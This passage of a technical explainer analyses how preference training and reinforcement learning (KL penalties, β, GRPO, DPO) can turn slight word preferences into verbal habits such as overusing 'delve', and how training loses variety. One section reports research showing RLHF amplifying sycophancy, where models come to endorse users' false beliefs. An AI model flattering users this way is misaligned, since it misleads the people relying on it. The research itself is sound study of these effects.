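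Reinforcement learning uses an even wider range of β values. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a β of 0.1, and *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses 0.001 for several Qwen models. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, removes the penalty and the reference model because two models would not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 "commonly used" and calculate that, with this value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

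That figure applies only if two near-synonyms differ in reward by 0.1, and in most of these runs they do not. The reward in training on mathematics or code usually depends on whether the answer is correct, so an answer with "delve into" gets the same score as an otherwise identical one with "explore". The reward gap is then zero, and dividing it by a small β does not make it larger. The smallest published values of β therefore come mostly from runs in which the reward does not favor one word over another. They would matter for vocabulary if a developer applied them to a reward model for chat.

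The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. Rewards for correct answers usually range from 0 to 1, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, the reward model gave the starting model's answers an average of about 11 and the trained models' answers about 15. This four-point difference between whole answers is much larger than a gap of 0.096 between words, but it doesn't cancel that gap. At the optimum, the odds between two answers that differ in one word depend only on the reward gap between those two answers, however much the rest of the text has improved.

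### Repeated rounds

A small preference can also grow if developers train more than once. One round shifts the log-odds between two words by the reward gap divided by β. If developers then use the tuned model as the new reference and train again with the same rewards, the log-odds shift by the same amount again. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that K rounds at a given β are equivalent to a single round at β/K. At β = 0.1, a word favored by a reward gap of 0.019 would go from 50% to 55% in one round, 72% in five and 87% in ten.

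*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that if exact updates of this kind continue indefinitely, the model ends up giving positive probability only to the answers with the highest reward. It divides the probability among those answers in the same proportions as the base model. However small the reward gap between two words, the probability of the worse-rewarded one eventually goes to zero. Raising β only makes this take longer.

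The tilt accumulates across rounds only if the reference model changes. If every round penalizes distance from the same original model, all rounds have the same optimum and repeating them adds nothing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a basic round in which developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train a model that starts from the supervised model and is penalized for diverging from it. A second round could increase the tilt only if the developers replaced the supervised model as the reference.

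*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested repeated DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, resetting the reference at each cycle to that cycle's starting model. It used β values from 0.025 to 0.4 and trained the model toward personality traits rather than words. When each cycle continued from the previous one, a trait labelled "bliss" grew strongly with little loss of coherence. When each cycle went back to the initial model, the traits "lucky" and "misanthropy" did not grow. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the two results involve different traits, and according to the paper's title, repeated fine-tuning mostly has little further effect.

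Published open recipes contain few rounds of preference optimization. *WildTrace* (2026), which reran the Olmo 3 recipe, used one pass of DPO followed by 450 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewards come largely from checkable answers, so only the DPO pass is likely to favor one near-synonym over another. Juzek and Ward complain that all the major companies obscure the details of how their models learn from feedback, so we can't tell how many rounds led to the overuse of "delve".

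Rewards can also change between rounds. Raters in the 2025 experiment chose the richer abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", a reward gap of about −0.14. If one round with a 52.4% preference had raised a word to 72% at β = 0.1, a second round with a 46.6% preference would lower it to about 40%. A habit that raters begin to notice could therefore reverse within a round or two.

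### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the same mathematics to study fairness, asking whether a model trained on human preferences will reproduce the division of opinion among the people who supplied them. In their opening example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the developer trains for reward with no penalty. This corresponds to β = 0 in the identity, where amplification is strongest. The model gives the majority's answer every time, because average reward is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward.

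The KL penalty prevents that outcome but introduces a different bias, which remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Because the sum includes the reference model's log-odds, the tuned model matches the raters only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Suppose β is 1. If raters split 51 to 49 and the reference model splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, the tuned model gives the preferred answer 61% of the time. If the reference model favours an answer 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the alternative, the tuned model still gives the unpopular answer about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the reference model is so lopsided that the raters' opinions make almost no difference.

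A slight preference would become a verbal habit through the process in the 51/49 example, where the reward overwhelms everything else because nothing restrains it. In preference collapse in this sense, the reference model instead overwhelms the reward, which happens more easily when β is large. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the first process. By its account, maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward less variety, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. Both processes follow from the same identity, with the reward term dominant in the first and the reference term dominant in the second.

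Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small, older models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt they generated two answers and computed the probability of the first relative to the second. The reference models' relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' were spread much more evenly. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is length, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer, so two answers of different lengths can differ enormously in probability. That explanation doesn't apply to two near-synonyms in one slot, where the rest of the sentence is the same and the odds are usually moderate.

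Xiao and colleagues also measured how far the tuned models' choices were from the reward model's, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. After standard RLHF, the distance was 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT. An alternative training method designed to reproduce the raters' split lowered it to 1.57 and 0.68, still far from a match. These results are weak evidence about amplification, though, because standard RLHF barely changed the models. The KL divergence between each tuned model and its reference never exceeded 0.05 at any of the three values of β they tried, so most of the mismatch probably existed before RLHF began.

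GX-Chen and colleagues later tested the formula more directly, using an artificial vocabulary. Their model started from an even distribution. When trained with a small β, it put almost all the probability on the best-rewarded token. With a large β, it kept more of the good options but also gave more probability to bad ones. This confirms the mathematics for 100 possible outputs and 3,000 training steps, but a language model has vastly more possible outputs, and a single reward gap between near-synonyms has to compete with every other difference that training is fitting.

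### Matching and maximizing

Whether a model should reproduce a 51/49 division of opinion or always give the majority's answer depends on the problem. Xiao and colleagues want it to reproduce the division only on prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste, and they have good reasons where there is no correct answer. For example, a restaurant chain asking whether its customers want a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether the split is 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

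On questions with a correct answer, matching the raters' split would be a mistake. If 90% of raters recognize the correct answer and 10% choose a wrong one, a model that matched them would be wrong one time in ten. Developers want the majority answer every time, and maximizing reward gets it by removing the noise in the raters' choices. In Mahadik and colleagues' main experiment, DPO improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 176 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means that an AI judge would prefer its answers to the starting model's about 73% of the time. A developer who sees a gain that large has little reason to want a model that reproduces its raters' disagreements.

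A 52.4% vote could reflect a slight difference in quality that everyone would recognize on reflection, or a difference in taste between "delve into" and "explore". The reward does not distinguish the two, so training treats them alike. For word choice, always using the preferred version brings little benefit. If raters prefer one version 52.4% of the time, a model that always writes it would win only about 51% of comparisons against a model that chose each version as often as raters prefer it. These comparisons also do not capture the harm from repetition, because each rater sees two answers at a time, and a reader notices a verbal habit only after seeing the same word in dozens of answers.

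## Can a word win when it is rewarded no more than its synonyms?

At the optimum of preference training, a word can't gain on its synonyms if it is rewarded no more than they are. The reward gap divided by β is zero, so a 60/40 lead for "delve into" over "explore" stays 60/40 however small β is. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves the matching result for the right-or-wrong rewards that developers use in mathematics and code. As β shrinks, the ideal model approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which he calls the filtered model. Any two correct answers keep the probability ratio they had before training.

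But a model approaches the optimum in small steps, and developers usually stop training long before it gets there. During training, a word can increase its lead over an equally rewarded synonym just because the model already uses that word more often.

### The likelier word gets the larger push

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses the simplest case. A model chooses one of several outcomes, receives a reward, and adjusts its raw scores by plain gradient ascent, which means many small steps in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. There is no penalty for leaving the reference model. The score of outcome i then rises at the rate p_i · a_i, where p_i is its current probability and a_i is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. The log-odds between outcomes i and j therefore change at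 the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

A word's probability affects its training because the model learns only from what it writes. If the model picks one word in 36% of attempts and another in 24%, the first gets 50% more updates. Two equally good words have the same advantage, so the more common word's lead grows while that advantage is positive. It stays positive as long as the model still sometimes writes something worse.

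Suppose a slot holds "delve into" at 36%, "explore" at 24% and a clumsy alternative at 40%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the clumsy one earns 0. As training removes the clumsy phrase, the shares go as follows:

| Clumsy alternative | "delve into" | "explore" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 24% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 1% | 79.7% | 19.3% | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 91.3% | 8.6% | 10.7 to 1 |

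These figures follow from a conserved quantity that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) found while proving a similar theorem in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. If z is a word's raw score, the difference in e^(−z) between two equally rewarded words never changes during training. As the score of "delve into" rises, its e^(−z) shrinks toward zero, but the e^(−z) of "explore" can't fall below the fixed difference. The score of "explore" therefore levels off while that of "delve into" keeps climbing, and the probability of "delve into" approaches 1.

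Training approaches this limit very slowly, though. The advantage of the two good words shrinks as the clumsy phrase becomes rarer, so their probabilities change more and more slowly. Reaching the third row of the table takes about nine times as long as reaching the second, and reaching the fourth takes about 75 times as long. A model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning probably writes few clumsy phrases. If the bad alternative starts at 2%, cutting it to 0.2% takes about 40 times as long as the first step in the table and increases the lead only from 1.5 to about 2.3.

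The same rule can also shrink a lead. If the third phrase earns a higher reward than the other two, both have a negative advantage, and the likelier one is pushed down more. By the time the third phrase fills 90% of the slot, the lead of "delve into" over "explore" has shrunk from 1.5 to about 1.2.

Supervised training lacks the multiplier, because the examples rather than the model's own output determine how often each word gets an update. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares the two objectives and finds that supervised training tends to raise the less likely of two acceptable words.

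An experiment in *Expected Return* tests the equal-reward case. An agent moves across a grid to one of two goals with identical rewards. There are 35 routes to one goal and 7 to the other, so an agent choosing evenly among the routes would reach the first goal 83% of the time. The agent was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and scores each against the group's average. Although the agent found both goals early in training and received a bonus for varied choices, it ended up going to the first goal nearly every time. A version that divides each reward by the outcome's frequency, which its designers offer as a remedy, kept reaching both goals.

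### Is collapse inevitable?

The theorem in *Expected Return* supports a narrower claim than the paper's statement that the collapse is "inevitable" and does not depend on the exploration strategy, the regularization or the optimization algorithm.

If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the word probabilities don't change. The paper says its argument does not need unequal rewards, but its equation requires at least one outcome to be worse than the rest, and the theorem by Barzdukas and colleagues includes this condition. A slot where all the likely words are equally good would keep its 60/40 split.

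The outcome also depends on the optimization algorithm. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas ordinary gradient ascent uses the change in the scores. This cancels the factor p_i, so each word's score rises at a rate set by its advantage alone. The scores of two equally rewarded words therefore rise together, and "delve into" keeps its 1.5-to-1 lead throughout training. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the resulting equation is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which two equally fit types keep their relative numbers while both displace a less fit one.

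With a KL penalty, the lead of "delve into" eventually returns to its level in the reference model. In the example above, with β = 0.1, the lead grows to about 2.1 to 1 by the time the clumsy phrase is down to 5%. After that the penalty is stronger than the fading push from the rewards, and the lead drifts back to 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.01 the lead peaks at around 3.5 to 1 and takes much longer to return, because the pull toward the reference is proportional to β. A run that stops near the peak leaves the model with a stronger preference for "delve into" than the reference model has, even though the rewards don't favor it over its synonyms.

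In more complicated problems the model may not return at all. Dymetman built a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols and is rewarded whenever the first symbol matches the last, which makes nine of the 27 possible sequences valid. One version was too simple to link the first symbol to the last, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them, although all nine valid sequences earned the same reward. A single word choice is easier, since a language model can represent any ratio between two words in a slot. But a version with enough capacity to represent the target still collapsed for small β. The steep early gain from avoiding invalid sequences pushed it toward a single answer before the penalty could spread its probability out. Starting from a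 solution with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

None of these idealized cases exactly matches how developers train language models. The most common reinforcement learning methods are GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO is based on. Both are closer to the plain-gradient case than to the natural-gradient one, because they take ordinary gradient steps on answers the model has just written, so the frequency multiplier is present, and published runs use a small KL penalty or none. DPO instead trains on a fixed set of comparisons. A word that becomes more common during the run does not appear in any more of the examples, so its gains don't lead to further gains in the same way.

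The formula for the optimum implies that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code should cause no verbal habits. The rich-get-richer dynamics suggest that it might, because this is the stage in which the model most often trains on its own output. How much it contributes to ordinary word choice is unknown. The equations also treat each word's score as independently adjustable, while in a real network the same weights produce all the scores, in every slot.

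PPO and GRPO may also favour common words because they stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it passes a set fraction, often 20%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this cap allows larger absolute gains for tokens that are already likely. With a 20% cap, a word at 60% can reach 72% in one round, while a word at 5% can reach only 6%. This matters less for near-synonyms, because two words that both hit the cap grow by the same factor and keep the same ratio.

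### Sampling noise

The equations above describe average behaviour, but a GRPO group may contain only eight or sixteen answers. In a sample that small, the split between two words rarely matches the model's true probabilities. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated this with three correct tokens that earned the same reward. Over 300 training steps, one token came to dominate even when all three started with equal probability, because random differences in the counts broke the tie and training then enlarged them. When the starting probabilities were more uneven, one token dominated sooner and it was easier to predict which one.

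A word that falls far enough behind its synonyms does not recover, even if it is just as good. A word with a 2% share appears in only about one in seven groups of eight samples, and it cannot be reinforced when it does not appear. Losses are therefore harder to reverse than gains.

Noise has no effect, however, when all the answers in a group are correct. Each answer's reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no change. A word gains by luck only when the answers differ in quality for other reasons and the word happens to appear in the better ones.

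Such luck may not average out over the thousands of slots in which a word could appear. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates problems that each start with perfectly balanced preferences, which only sampling noise can tip, but that all share one parameter. It attributes collapse, in which every problem ends with the same answer, to this sharing. The simulations reward whatever answer the model gives most often, which makes collapse much easier than under a fixed reward. They may still be relevant to word choice, because a language model's weights for "delve" are also shared across slots, and a verbal habit requires the same word to win in most of them.

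Experiments with random rewards test the effect of noise in real language models. If a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward, every answer has the same expected reward, so the ideal model is the reference model. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for genuine rewards. The cap on updates may have strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. The model may also have seen the test problems before, or bad rewards may harm strong models less. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the question remains open, according to the survey.

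In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ruled out some of these explanations by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after its developers had switched to more task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run reached 80%. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and never exceeded 9.5%. Random rewards can therefore raise a model's accuracy a lot, but the gain varies widely between runs and depends on what the model could nearly do already.

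Models from different companies share favourite Korean words, which is evidence against noise alone as the cause but is consistent with the rich-get-richer effect. If companies pretrain on similar text, their models would start with the same word slightly ahead, and training would then widen that lead in each model.

### Credit by association

Reward goes to whole answers, so a word can also become more common because it tends to appear in answers that are rewarded for other reasons. This can happen even at the optimum, where equally rewarded words keep their original ratio only when the rest of the answer is the same.

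Suppose the reference model writes half its answers in a formal style and half in a plain one. It uses "delve into" in 80% of slots in the formal style and 40% in the plain style, or 60% overall. Raters slightly prefer the formal style, by a reward gap of 0.2 (a vote of 55 to 45), and have no preference about the verb. At β = 0.1, training raises the share of formal answers from 50% to 88%. The verb's share within each style stays the same, but its overall share rises to 75%. It can't rise above 80% this way, so association alone can't turn a word into a habit unless the favoured kind of answer already uses it in nearly every slot.

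Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied models' tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but the theorem covers any trait of an answer, including whether it contains a given word. A trait becomes more common in the ideal tuned model exactly when the reference model's answers with the trait have a higher average exp(reward/β) than its answers without it. When β is large, this means that answers with the trait have a higher average reward.

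When β is small, a few excellent answers can matter more than the average. If answers containing a word earn a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while all answers without it earn 0.2, the answers with the word are worse on average. At β = 1, training slightly lowers the word's odds, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 300. A word could therefore become common even if raters score answers containing it lower on average, as long as it appears in the very best answers.

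For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with openly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the false belief became more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. A suspected verbal tic could be tested in the same way, by comparing the average reward of answers with and without the word. OpenAI's audit of the "goblin" reward was essentially this comparison.

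Training can also reinforce a phrase because it appears in answers that are rewarded for something else. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to begin about half its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob". On one set of multiple-choice questions, Alice answered and Bob refused. They then trained the model with a reward for correct answers only, regardless of the name. The model learned to say "I am Alice" almost every time. It kept saying this on a second set of questions that Bob would have answered, and so refused them. The same pattern appeared when one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The researchers built in a perfect link between the opening phrase and success, and no ordinary verb is so closely tied to the quality of an answer. But developers can create weaker links unintentionally, for example by pairing answers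 from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one, as in Olmo 3's preference data.

### A test on models with known pretraining

These mechanisms are hard to test in commercial models, whose pretraining data is secret, so Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data combined mathematical documents with worked solutions in recognizable formats. TinyGSM solutions are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions are code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. They then used PPO to train the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

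The models quickly came to write almost everything in one format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the problems. When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still favoured that format but kept some prose solutions, as one would expect if the KL penalty opposes a shift to one format without reversing its direction.

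The format that started ahead did not always win. At first, one model wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it converged on TinyGSM, whose solutions were more often correct. That is consistent with the rule p_i · a_i, because the less accurate format can have a negative advantage however common it is. A second model, which had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar split. TinyGSM was again more accurate at the start, but this model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first. The simple rule can't explain this, since with fixed rewards the more accurate of two formats should win. A likely reason is that a real network also gets better at solving problems within a format as it trains, so the rewards change. The 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, its rarest format at the start.

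Expert iteration, an alternative to PPO, produced only a mild shift toward one format. This method collects the model's correct solutions, removes duplicates and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Zhao and colleagues attribute the milder shift to restarting from the original model in each round. Removing duplicates may also have helped, because it reduces the advantage of solutions the model writes often.

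Formats differ in accuracy, so when one takes over, the cause is mostly unequal rewards. Quotation marks are a closer parallel to near-synonyms, because single and double marks do the same job in a program and the choice between them didn't affect the reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both kinds around the explanatory notes in its programs, but during training it settled almost exclusively on single marks. Rich-get-richer dynamics or sampling noise could have caused this. So could association, because the model was becoming more accurate as it conformed more closely to TinyGSM's usual style, and the single marks may have come with the solutions that worked.

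## Is "mode-seeking" the right description of what training does?

When a model settles on one format or one kind of quotation mark, researchers often say that its training is "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. The term "mode-seeking" comes from the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions whose value depends on which one the average is taken over.

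Suppose a model has to imitate a target distribution with two peaks and a valley between them. The reverse KL divergence averages over what the model produces, so it mainly penalizes the model for producing things that are rare in the target. The forward KL divergence averages over what the target produces, so it mainly penalizes the model for missing things that are common there. In this invented example, lower values mean a closer match:

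| | Left peak | Valley | Right peak | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Narrow model | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Wide model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two-peaked model | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |

A model that can form only one peak must fit a two-peaked target with either a narrow shape over one peak or a wide shape over both. Reverse KL favours the narrow shape, and forward KL favours the wide one. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, gives the formal reason. An outcome that the model never produces adds nothing to the reverse KL, but it makes the forward KL infinite if the target ever produces it. Dropping a peak still raises the reverse KL above zero, because the model must then put too much probability on the other peak. With two equal peaks, the reverse KL is then ln 2, or about 0.69.

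Standard RLHF and DPO use a reverse KL penalty, which averages over the tuned model's own answers. Many accounts conclude from this that the penalty causes the loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reverse KL as concentrating probability on a few high-reward responses, and presents a version of DPO with other divergences as a way to adjust this. *SAGE*, a training method for reasoning models, starts from the similar view that the penalty can concentrate learning on the strategies a model already uses most.

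### A lopsided target

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the contrast between picking and covering holds only for models too simple to copy the target. In the last row of the table, a model that can form two peaks reaches zero under both divergences. A language model can give each option its own probability, so it is much closer to this case than to a model with a single peak. The guarantee that *TMPO* claims for forward KL also holds for reverse KL. By Pinsker's inequality, if either divergence is below 0.02, no outcome's probability is off by more than 10 percentage points.

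If a flexible model ends up with one peak, the more likely reason is that its target has only one. Standard regularized training minimizes the reverse KL to the ideal distribution derived earlier, which is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β). When β is small, this target puts nearly all its probability on the best-rewarded answer, so even perfect training would lose variety.

Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one changes the target. The ideal probability of each answer becomes

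β × reference probability / (Λ − reward),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, training with this penalty does not minimize a forward KL to any fixed target, so the reputation of forward KL for covering everything doesn't carry over. For two words that start level, with the reward gap of 0.096 from Juzek and Ward's raters, the two formulas give these shares to the preferred word:

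| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 80% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 95% |

At small β, the forward penalty suppresses the losing word less, because that word's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But a word that fills 95% of the slots where it could appear is still a verbal habit. If the two words earn the same reward, both formulas preserve the original ratio between the words.

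GX-Chen and colleagues trained on their artificial 100-token vocabulary with each kind of penalty, and both produced one peak or two depending on β. They then asked a real model, Qwen2.5 3B, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. It earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary regularization ended up giving a single answer. Most gave "1", which the model already favoured before this training.

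This result fits their theory less well than it seems. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target distribution keeps the untrained model's ratio between them, and an ideal run would never reverse their ranking. But if most runs, rather than all, settled on "1", then some settled on "2". The rich-get-richer effect and sampling noise explain those runs better than the shape of the target distribution does.

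A second version of the experiment, which kept the same divergence and changed only the target, supports them more directly. They raised the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely writes, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, with either direction of the penalty.

Their experiment on open-ended chat shows little collapse to explain. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO, with a standard error of about 0.25. The variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497 on their scale, although variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. With the adjusted rewards, the average number of distinct answers was 4.14 under a reverse penalty and 4.62 under a forward one.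 The forward penalty may preserve more variety, but the gap of 0.48 is only about twice the standard error of either figure, too little to rule out chance.

### The case against reverse KL

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety. They measure variety by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that repeats one approach gains little from extra attempts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries and tested it on the training benchmark (BIRD), another query benchmark (Spider), and mathematics, which was not part of training.

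| Model | BIRD, one greedy attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward-KL method | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on the benchmark Li, Zhou and colleagues trained for. The forward method did much better elsewhere, but it differs from the reverse-KL baseline in more than direction. They first had the starting model attempt every training problem eight times. On the problems it solved at least six times, about a quarter of the total, they trained only with a forward KL computed from the starting model's correct answers. On the rest, they used the reward with no KL penalty.

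Minimizing forward KL on stored answers amounts to supervised training on them, as Li, Zhou and colleagues note when they compare the method to rehearsal. On those problems, the target is therefore the distribution of correct answers the model wrote before training, which is much broader than the target defined by a reward and a small β. Their results support changing the target at least as much as changing the divergence. Applying reverse KL to the same problems, also without a reward, would separate the two effects.

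The amount of rehearsal also mattered. One variant, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), used every problem for both rehearsal and reward. Its 16-attempt score on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but its greedy score fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

In another experiment, closer to verbal habits, they built a model that wrote database queries in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question after training. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while with forward KL the model kept far more of its styles. The shape of the target doesn't explain this collapse either. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal model keeps its correct answers in their original proportions, so all five styles should survive.

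The collapse probably happened on the way to the target, where the direction of the divergence does matter. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* compares the two directions when the target is an even split among correct answers. Both have the same minimum, but the reverse KL weights its corrections by the model's current probabilities, so it barely raises the probability of an answer that has nearly vanished. The effect can be calculated for two words with a 50/50 target. When the model is at 60/40, both directions push the log-odds back about equally hard. At 99/1 the forward KL pushes eleven times as hard as the reverse KL, and at 99.9/0.1 about seventy times as hard.

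Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also attribute lost variety to reverse KL, but their derivation suggests that the target distribution is the cause. They treat GRPO as minimizing the reverse KL to a distribution proportional to exp(reward/α), with α shrinking to zero. In that limit the target is the single best answer, so a model that matches it has no variety, whichever direction of KL is minimized. Their GRPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

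The DMPO method adds a broader target. For each group of eight attempts, it computes the shares that exp(reward/α) would assign, with α = 1/15, and penalizes the squared difference between those shares and the model's own relative probabilities. The penalty is the same whether the model's share is above or below the target by a given amount. On ten kinds of hard optimization puzzle presented as images, DMPO reached 43.1% of the quality of a conventional solver's answers, against 38.4% for GRPO. Lowering α to 1/20, which concentrates the target more on the highest-reward attempts, cut DMPO's score to 38.2%, slightly below GRPO's.

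The type of loss also mattered, since a Jensen–Shannon version scored only 38.6%. But Jensen–Shannon is usually considered mode-covering, so the distinction between mode-seeking and mode-covering doesn't explain the difference. These scores also measure quality rather than variety, and the DMPO model's word-by-word choices were more predictable than the GRPO model's.

Much of the dispute arises because researchers use "reverse KL" for different things. GX-Chen and colleagues mean the penalty that ties a model to its reference, while Li, Li and colleagues mean reward maximization itself. Both groups, along with Li, Zhou and colleagues, find that maximizing reward with little restraint loses variety and that training toward a broader distribution restores some of it. *SAGE* fits this pattern despite its diagnosis, because it keeps a KL penalty and reshapes the reference distribution.

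The papers disagree on whether changing the direction of the penalty is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues report that both directions fail if nothing else changes. Li, Zhou and colleagues succeeded with a forward KL penalty, but their method also removed the reward wherever it applied the penalty. Citing a 2025 analysis by Tang and Munos, GX-Chen and colleagues add that some implementations of GRPO may have used a forward KL penalty by accident. If so, some of the collapse that others blame on reverse KL happened without it.

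### Sharpening as a reward for likely text

The formula for the target also describes sharpening exactly. Mittal and colleagues produce pure sharpening by replacing the usual reward with the log-probability the starting model assigns to an answer, so sharpening is a tilt whose reward comes from the model itself. The reward gap between two words then equals their starting log-odds, and training with a penalty of weight β multiplies those log-odds by 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.5 the factor is 3, which turns a 60% to 40% split between two words into 77% to 23%. Without a penalty, the ideal model always writes the starting model's most likely answer.

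Sharpening was compared with training on rewards for correct answers in three small models, all already instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5 3B solved 58.3% of 500 mathematics problems before training. Rewards for correct answers raised this to 66.9%. Sharpening raised it to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but by the end of training the score had fallen to 19.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the best sharpened checkpoint reached 40.9%, against 51.5% with rewards for correct answers. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also did better with rewards for correct answers than with sharpening. Combining the two, with only slight sharpening, sometimes helped there, but only marginally.

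The collapse comes from the objective. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the most likely answers are very short ones. The training reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the optimizer was maximizing the reward that Mittal and colleagues had set. When they trained on responses of fixed length, Qwen2.5 finished at 60.0% accuracy.

This failure is weak evidence about vocabulary, because near-synonyms are about the same length. The experiments are still relevant because they make explicit that, at the optimum, training sharpens a model only if the reward favours text that the model already finds likely. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward on open-ended writing, which is closer to word choice. A model rewarded for its own confidence collapsed toward high-probability outputs, with less diversity and less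 meaningful content. Ordinary preference training has no explicit reward of this kind, but a reward model could still supply one if it scored predictable prose higher. The base model's favourite words would then become tics. That is a guess, but researchers could check it by comparing reward scores with the base model's probabilities.

### Two words in one slot

When a single slot has two near-synonyms, training sets only their log-odds, and a language model can represent any value. No low-probability region separates the two words, and the model can cover both. A model that minimizes either forward or reverse KL divergence therefore matches the target's log-odds exactly, so "mode-seeking" explains nothing beyond the reward gap, β and the reference model's lead. If "delve into" goes from 60% to 95%, either the target was that lopsided or training enlarged the lead beyond the target.

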